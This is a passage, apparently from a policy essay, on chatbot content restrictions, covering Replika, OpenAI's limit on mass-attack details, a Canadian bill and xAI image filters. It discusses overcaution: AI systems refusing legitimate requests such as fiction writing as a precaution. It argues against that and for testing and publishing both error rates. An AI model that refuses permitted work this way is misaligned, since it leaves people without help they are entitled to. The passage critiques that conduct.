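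There are already signs of the same problem with chatbots. Replika's removal of erotic role-play, OpenAI's new limit on details of past mass attacks and the Canadian bill's rule on ending conversations each treat a large group of people alike because a small share of them may pose or face a risk, though none of these measures is absurd.

The harm done by blocking legitimate requests depends on the kind of request. Hardly anyone has a good reason to make a sexual image of a real person without consent, so a filter that also blocks a few harmless edits does little harm, and governments were right to push xAI hard and fast. But most people who have conversations about violence or suicide are frightened, curious or writing fiction. For these conversations, it is safer to require providers to test their safeguards and publish both kinds of error, harmful requests missed and harmless ones blocked,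 than to require them to block, because they then have no reason to refuse a novelist as a precaution.
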